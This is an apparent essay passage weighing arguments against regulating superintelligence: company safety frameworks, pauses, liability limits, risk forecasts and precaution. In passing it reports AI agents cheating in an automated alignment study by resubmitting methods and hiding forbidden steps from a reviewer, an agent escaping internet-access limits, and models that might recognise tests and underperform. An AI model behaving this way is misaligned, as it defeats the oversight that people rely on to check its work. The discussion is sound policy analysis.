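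So the plans affect what companies release. But companies have a lot of discretion at every step, as seven outside experts found when they graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Few thresholds are numerical. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgment may have been right, but outsiders have little to check it against when the threshold is described only in words.

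The tests can also come late. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use". OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the index found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no framework.

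### Having AI align AI

A safety framework specifies when a developer needs safeguards, but it doesn't explain how to align a system smarter than the people who train it. In much of today's training, people, or models that stand in for them, judge a model's answers and reward the good ones. This stops working when the judge can't tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one.

To study whether people could supervise a superintelligence, researchers have a weak model supervise the training of a strong one. The weak model stands in for the humans and the strong model for the superintelligence. If the strong model does better than its supervisor could have taught it to, there is some hope that people could supervise a superintelligence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave this research problem to AI agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments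 and outperformed human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that alignment has more promising ideas than people to test them. If AI can do the testing, the progress that makes AI more dangerous also speeds up the work of making it safe.

The best evidence for this hope comes from a study in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each one, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on one another's results. Chen and colleagues scored each method on several tests by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

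closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no improvement on just one of the tests scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour without much loss of general ability. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a first trial on a frontier model, a similar agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and came close to the released version's scores on the same ten problems.

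According to Anthropic, the best of Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favors Claude, because its score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to write down an idea and no chance to test or revise it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. A fairer conclusion is that AI can search through many possible fixes cheaply, at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each human.

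The study's title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "well-characterized", but the qualification is important. Good tests already existed for these problems, so nobody had to trust Claude's opinion about whether a fix worked. The hard part of aligning a superintelligence is that people may have no such test. A system clever enough to recognise a test could pass it and behave differently afterwards.

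Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, because Claude had cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by hiding a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer that checked each method's code was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which might miss the same errors as the researcher. A few cheats do little harm when a separate test shows whether a method works. But Bowkis and colleagues (2026), whom the study cites, argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people can't reliably spot the errors. Aligning a superintelligence is probably one of these tasks.

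### Pauses and withheld releases

Sceptics of regulation can also point to OpenAI's training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the trial-and-error training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

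Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta delayed its Muse model for months, according to a post by its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence for the argument than the pauses, most of which followed an embarrassing accident. Here the company found a problem in its own tests and gave up a product it could have sold.

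These decisions were expensive, and a company that cared only about its next quarter would probably not have made them. They are evidence that developers take some risks seriously, but weaker evidence of how developers would handle superintelligence, because each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and a company gives up far less by delaying a few weeks than by forgoing a superintelligence that a rival might build.

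Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators working inside a company could learn much of what its staff know, but this would help little unless they could also publish their findings or stop a training run.

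### Promises that changed

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

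The rationale for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic's safeguards against its own technology now depend partly on what its competitors do, which no company's plan can control. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause. Stuart Russell, one of the graders, said in July that companies were planning to release new systems ["even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so"]. He overstated this, since a policy that permits such a release doesn't show that the company plans one, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

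The institute's grades are low, especially for "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for controlling highly advanced AI and its monitoring and research.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
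| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The source is not neutral. The institute published the Statement on Superintelligence and runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are themselves prominent advocates. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the Statement, although it falls outside the existential safety category. The graders used evidence only up to 3 June, so they could not credit the pauses that followed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades mostly measure policies and disclosure rather than how safely a model behaves.

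A reader who distrusts the letters can still use the facts behind them, such as whether a company has published a framework and whether its leaders can overrule its safety group. These facts don't depend on anyone's opinion of a ban.

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure any problems are fixed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step", as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports.

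He has a point, since the index had criticised several of these companies for lacking such audits and committees. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, and it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its four commitments oblige a company to fix problems but not to stop training in the meantime. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the retreat from the earlier pledges suggests that a moral obligation does little to restrain a company when a competitor is close behind.

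### What developers say they need

Wang's essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*, published on 22 November 2026, fits poorly with the view that developers' safety plans suffice. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to build it safely. He wrote that a good outcome would probably require "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

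Unlike his forecast, Wang's view of the default path goes against his interest, which makes it harder to dismiss. If he is right, it isn't enough for each company to follow its present plan. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that Wang doesn't say that Meta will slow down or that the government should make it do so. The next day Wang defended Meta's record and said that Zuckerberg had called for all companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. That would be a meaningful change if every company did it, but Zuckerberg's call isn't binding.

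Other developers have gone further and asked for binding rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of accidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). These requests weaken the argument that developers can manage without rules.

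One could answer that developers who call for regulation want rules that would shut out smaller competitors, or that they are only being polite. The index's graders note that OpenAI opposed a Californian safety law and backtracked on legislation in Illinois within a month, which gives some support for doubting developers' sincerity. But if companies' public statements about safety are insincere, their safety plans deserve less trust too, which undermines the argument that those plans suffice.

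### Competition and the cost of waiting

Developers don't have to be reckless for their plans to fail. Suppose that two companies, each worth $1 trillion, are about to release similar models. Each could wait three months to run more checks. A company that skips the checks adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out both companies, an expected loss of $10 billion for each. A company that waits while its rival goes ahead loses $30 billion of business to the rival. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. The results for the first company are:

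| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 0 | −$40 billion |
| First company goes ahead | +$20 billion | −$20 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the first company does better by going ahead, and the rival faces the same choice. So both go ahead and lose $20 billion each, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Economists call this a collective action problem, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes AI developers as stuck in one. It adds that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

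A rule that made both companies wait would leave each better off by its own standards. This may be why executives who would not stop alone say they would welcome a joint halt. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

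The problem is less severe if the leading company is far enough ahead to lose little by waiting, or if customers avoid companies that cut corners. These conditions probably help with ordinary safety, but they aren't reliable when several companies are within months of one another and competing to build superintelligence.

### Where liability stops

The argument's last premise is that courts can make a careless developer pay damages. For ordinary harms this is a serious deterrent, because it gives a company a reason to prevent harm even if no official tells it how. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves, and the index mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

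But a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed what follows from this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. A company with assets *A* expects to lose only

*p* × min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, because it can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth. It has no financial reason to spend $30 billion on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would save everyone else far more than it costs. The gap grows with the size of the disaster, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue the company.

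A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its developers too, so they have more than a financial motive to prevent this. But executives who fear for their own lives still take other people's lives into account only as far as they care about them. That fear also does little to restrain someone who thinks the risk is tiny or that a rival will build the system regardless.

Lawmakers could extend liability, for instance by requiring insurance, although insurers have limited assets too. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk it took while it still can. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants criminal liability for executives, and the Sanders bill would imprison some decision-makers for reckless violations. The threat of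 prison can deter someone whose company has nothing left to lose, but the law would have to punish dangerous conduct before the catastrophe, since no court could act after an extinction. All of these measures would be new outside rules, and the argument claims that developers' safety plans make such rules unnecessary.

### Knowledge and authority

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that the threat of a lawsuit works better than regulation when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does. Rules set in advance work better when the company couldn't pay for the harm or could escape being sued. A superintelligence developer fits both cases, so a sensible law would use the developer's knowledge without letting the developer decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

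A developer can supply the evidence about a model's safety without deciding whether that evidence is sufficient. Under an audit duty or a licensing scheme, the developer can design the tests and safeguards, and an outsider can check whether they are good enough. The American government has already done something like this. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model, and released it to the public on 9 July. Officials evidently didn't think the companies' own decisions were enough, and checking GPT-5.6 didn't take years.

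The argument from developers' knowledge is strongest against rules that ignore what developers learn. A pause at 10²⁵ operations would stop harmless and dangerous models alike, whatever their developers' tests had shown. A law that prescribed particular safeguards could also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind, for example, has added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and amending a detailed statute to cover them might have taken longer.

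The argument is much weaker against a law that requires each developer to have a plan, follow it and let an outsider check that it does. The White House accord itself says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the signatories mean to keep their promises, such a law would place little extra burden on them, and it would also bind companies that never signed.

The argument works against a conditional ban on superintelligence only if developers know how to control a superintelligence. If they do, they can present their evidence and ask for the ban to end. Until then, their superior knowledge of today's models is a reason to consult them about the risk, but it doesn't give them the right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

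## The argument that the risk is too speculative

The case for regulation weighs the cost of a rule against *p*, the chance of a catastrophe without it. Someone who can't show that *p* is small can still object that nobody knows what it is:

1. A government should restrict people's freedom because of a danger only if it can justify its estimate of that danger to them.
2. Nobody can justify an estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity.
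3. So governments should not restrict AI development because of that chance, at least until they have better evidence.

Supporters of this argument only have to show that the people who fear superintelligence are guessing, not that it is impossible, distant or harmless.

### How people arrived at the estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and researchers have tried to get better estimates by asking large groups.

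Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The question had no deadline, so one respondent could have had 2040 in mind and another 2400.

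Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the framing of the question, and others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace says misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is. Results certainly depend on who responds. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who attend such events.

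The Forecasting Research Institute instead ran a tournament, from June to October 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute now also runs a standing panel, which it last asked about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. Panellists gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

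| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |

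Each of the last two figures is conditional on one scenario, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. Someone who accepted both figures and gave each scenario a 50% chance would put the overall chance at 6%. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates of the chance of extinction that differed eightfold, and months of argument changed few minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. Part of the gap may come from different expectations about when superintelligence will arrive. Superforecasters have recently expected AI milestones later than they happened, and someone who thinks superintelligence is far away will give it less chance of killing everyone by 2100. Asking about slow and rapid AI progress separately removes some of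 this disagreement.

The gap also depends on the size of the disaster. The 2026 panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70%, experts at 62%, and the public at 35%. So skilled forecasters do expect AI to do serious harm, and the disagreement is about whether it would kill a large share of humanity.

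### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, make the fullest version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments restricting people on the basis of a forecast, though not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a government owes the public reasons for its restrictions, and they see only three ways to justify a probability.

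One way to estimate a risk is to look at how often similar cases turned out badly, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI, and the substitutes that forecasters have tried, such as the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animals, provide no evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence.

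Another way to estimate a risk without precedent is to deduce it from a theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would darken the sky. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, an AI expert near the top of the experts' range gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster near the bottom of the superforecasters' range. The forecasters' written explanations contained much the same speculation as ordinary conversations about superintelligent AI.

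A good track record would normally be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it doesn't help here. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her floor matters for only 1% of events, and there only slightly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, her average score is worse by something like *ε*², where *ε* is the 1% floor. The random error in an average of *N* scores shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so to detect the difference takes about

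*N* ≈ 1/*ε*⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If both forecasters were tested on 10,000 events that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, about 10 would happen. The cautious forecaster would have predicted 100, so her mistake would be obvious. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or bankruptcies may not carry over to forecasting extinction by AI.

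They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates could be too low but set them aside, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable to differ from religious ones. This complaint applies quite well to the prediction of extinction within a decade, which can only be refuted by waiting ten years. Claims about the steps on the way are easier to test. For example, engineers can check now whether a model can break out of an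 isolated environment.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about the risk estimates. A 3% estimate for extinction by AI is very different from a 3% estimate for a car crash, and readers easily confuse the two. They recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. A survey can avoid this problem by asking researchers what they want done. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is clearer than a median probability, but it doesn't show whether the researchers have good reasons.

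The weaker premise is that governments need a defensible probability of harm before they restrict anything. Countries negotiated limits on warheads without waiting for a reliable estimate of the chance of nuclear war, and they had no useful record of past nuclear wars to base one on. Regulators require the maker of a new drug to show that it is safe, without first having to calculate the odds that it is dangerous. When an activity may harm people who never agreed to it, the burden of proof often lies with whoever wants to continue it.

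Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take seriously an unexplained 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody should, but there is evidence for the danger from superintelligence, even if it doesn't yield a probability. Several companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence, and their current models have already attacked other firms.

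Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a forecast of their own. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader objected beneath the essay, the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asks why governments shouldn't also want policies that would help if it were high.

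### The same rule under two estimates

An example shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose superintelligence could kill all 8.2 billion people alive only if somebody builds it, it is misaligned, and the misalignment proves fatal. Multiplying the three chances gives the overall risk. Suppose also that a rule removes a tenth of that risk.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds it | 50% | 5% |
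| It is misaligned, if built | 40% | 10% |
| It kills everyone, if misaligned | 10% | 1% |
| Overall risk | 2% | 0.005% |
| Expected lives the rule saves | 16.4 million | 41,000 |
| Value at $10 million a life | $164 trillion | $410 billion |

None of the six inputs is absurd. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that everyone dying is the most likely outcome, so he would find even the higher estimate far too low. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Someone who agrees with him might choose 1% for the last step. Modest differences at each step multiply into a 400-fold difference in the result.

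The figure of $10 million a life is slightly less than American regulators typically use and much more than poorer countries could pay, but a lower figure would give the same pattern. A $10 billion audit scheme would be worth having on either estimate, since even on the lower one it would only have to remove about a quarter of 1% of the risk to pay for itself. A $5 trillion pause would be well worth its cost on the higher estimate but would cost more than it saved on the lower one. Ignorance about the risk is therefore a strong objection to expensive rules but a weak one to cheap rules.

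It doesn't follow from so wide a range that the truth lies somewhere around the middle. Nor do the two estimates cancel out. Someone who thinks them equally likely to be right should put the risk at

(2% + 0.005%)/2 ≈ 1%,

which makes the rule worth about 8.2 million expected lives, half the higher figure and 200 times the lower one. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainties span several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate the average. He calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. His warning is right for someone who wants to know what kind of world they probably live in. For someone deciding whether to buy insurance, the average is still the right figure, because the unlikely bad cases are the ones that insurance is for.

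The example also assumes that the rule works, and a probability of doom doesn't help check this. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that an estimate of the danger from asteroids can ignore what people might do about them, so it gives a baseline for measuring the benefit of a defence. AI has no such baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. This may be the most serious problem with the calculation. On the higher estimate, a restriction that made the risk a tenth *larger* would cause 16.4 million expected deaths.

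### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics sometimes call the calculation a Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to return many times the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make the expected gain exceed the contents of the wallet. Since it would be foolish to hand over the wallet, something must be wrong with letting a tiny chance of a vast outcome override everything else.

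The charge of speculation is fair against one argument for regulation. Some people count everyone who might ever be born as well as the living, which makes extinction so bad that almost any chance of it outweighs almost any downside of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, that an infinitesimal chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God. Evidence about how likely extinction is then no longer matters. The same reasoning could support the opposite policy, since there is some tiny chance that a ban would prevent the one superintelligence able to save humanity from a later disaster.

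The Pascal's mugging objection is much less fair against the worked example, which counts only people now alive. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is not tiny in the relevant sense. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1%, and most people accept seat belt laws as a reasonable response to it. The lower estimate, 0.005%, is one in 20,000, and the US Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollutants over lifetime cancer risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The agency's figures have better evidence behind them, but that is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, which doesn't depend on the size of the risk.

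### Ball's case for a government that reacts

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who opposed a ban "until proven safe", takes the danger seriously but still wants governments to wait. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or 90%, though he thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity. He said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people have an impulse and the government responds to it.

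Ball's main worry is that early rules are hard to undo. Open-weight models, for example, might protect the public by keeping a few AI companies from gaining too much power, or they might be terrible. Ball doesn't know which, and a law passed now would commit a country to one answer. He also points out that future systems may remember what they learn on the job. Today's rules might need little change if the systems do this with a very long context, but a safety test before release would soon be out of date if they do it by continually altering their own parameters. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises the view in his notes by saying that premature rules could address the wrong problem with the wrong tools through the wrong institutions.

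Ball makes an exception for threats that are already well defined. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a large enough quantum computer would break the encryption in common use. They also know the remedy, so the American government set standards for new encryption before anyone had built such a machine. Ball thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar, but not the governance of AI systems as a whole. He said that being 60% or 70% confident in a vision of the future is not enough to impose it on everyone else.

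His own record is a fair test of this approach. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill about catastrophic risks from frontier models, which the governor vetoed. Within about a month of the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Ball concluded that the risks were closer than he had thought. In 2025 he supported a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. He notes that no catastrophe happened in the meantime that the first bill would have prevented. He had also judged the technology well, since he said in the interview that improved versions of existing models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude helped to do so 14 months later. (Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.)

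Waiting worked, but the models were too weak at the time to cause a catastrophe. Wiblin replies in the interview that a government that waits until a danger is clear may act too late. He adds that early rules give officials time to learn from their mistakes, and that there will never be a calm moment with full information.

### What waiting costs

The dispute between Ball and Wiblin is largely about warnings. Let *w* be the chance that, if a catastrophe is on its way, a clear warning comes early enough for the government to pass the same rule and for it to work equally well. Waiting gives up protection only when no such warning comes. So when *p* is small, acting now beats waiting roughly if

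*p* × *r* × *L* × (1 − *w*) > *C*,

where *r* is again the share of the risk that the rule removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost. If a timely warning is certain, the left side is zero and Ball is right to wait. If *w* is 90%, the benefit of acting early falls to a tenth, which is $16.4 trillion on the higher estimate in the example and $41 billion on the lower one. That is still enough to justify a cheap rule on either.

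Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. If such an event happened at all, they gave it a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying these medians suggests an overall chance of only about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, as some forecasters expect, there is a good chance that no disaster of this size will have come first to serve as a warning. The accidents of 2026 were smaller warnings, and they led to bills and hearings but have not yet led to a binding law on superintelligence in the United States.

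A mistaken rule is also easier to correct than a mistaken delay in regulating. Congress can repeal a law, even if Ball is right that it seldom does so promptly, but extinction is irreversible. This is a reason to accept some unnecessary regulation, but only within limits, because a long pause could also do permanent harm to people who would die before a delayed cure arrived.

### The precautionary principle

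In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle from international environmental law to AI. As they state it, where significant harm is possible and delay may have irreversible consequences, governments should not postpone preventive measures just because the science is uncertain. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI.

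The legal claim is ambitious, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. They rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero, but that is true of almost everything. Even if they are right that states have a duty to address the risk, a state might meet that duty with audits rather than a ban on superintelligence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that the strong form of the principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, forbids everything, including doing nothing. For example, patients may die from a drug if it is approved, or for lack of it if it is banned. In his view, people think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for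 Risk Analysis, describes the same tendency in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*. He says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, so they worry more about flying than about driving, although driving is more dangerous.

Applied to AI, Sunstein's criticism defeats the argument that superintelligence must be banned simply because it might be catastrophic, since a ban might have terrible consequences too. The criticism leaves intact the milder principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing *cost-effective* measures. Sunstein himself accepts a narrow exception for the worst outcomes when nobody can assign them probabilities, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. Extinction by AI seems to be such a case. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are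 worthless, Sunstein's exception becomes more relevant.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A legislature can pass a rule now that has no effect until a stated capability appears. It might require a licence for further training once an outside tester finds that a developer's model can, for example, escape a standard isolated environment or do a research team's work without supervision. The rule restricts nobody unless the capability appears, and then a warning only weeks before the danger is enough, because the years of drafting and debate are already over. Such a rule raises *w* in the formula.

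The American government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the advantage of having powers ready. The government used an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could act quickly because Congress had passed the export-control laws years before. Ball could count the suspension as a success for reactive government, but it depended on those existing laws.

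These rules have weaknesses. Somebody has to run the tests from the beginning, so a duty to submit to testing can't wait for the trigger. A vague trigger can lead to borderline judgements like those companies already make under their own safety frameworks. A capable model might recognise the test and underperform, and a model that keeps learning, as in Ball's example, could acquire the capability after it had passed.

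Even so, much of this should be acceptable to people who distrust the probability estimates. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy, and regular outside testing serves that aim. They reject drastic interventions, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A dormant rule would impose drastic measures only if the evidence they ask for arrived.

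### The Distraction Argument

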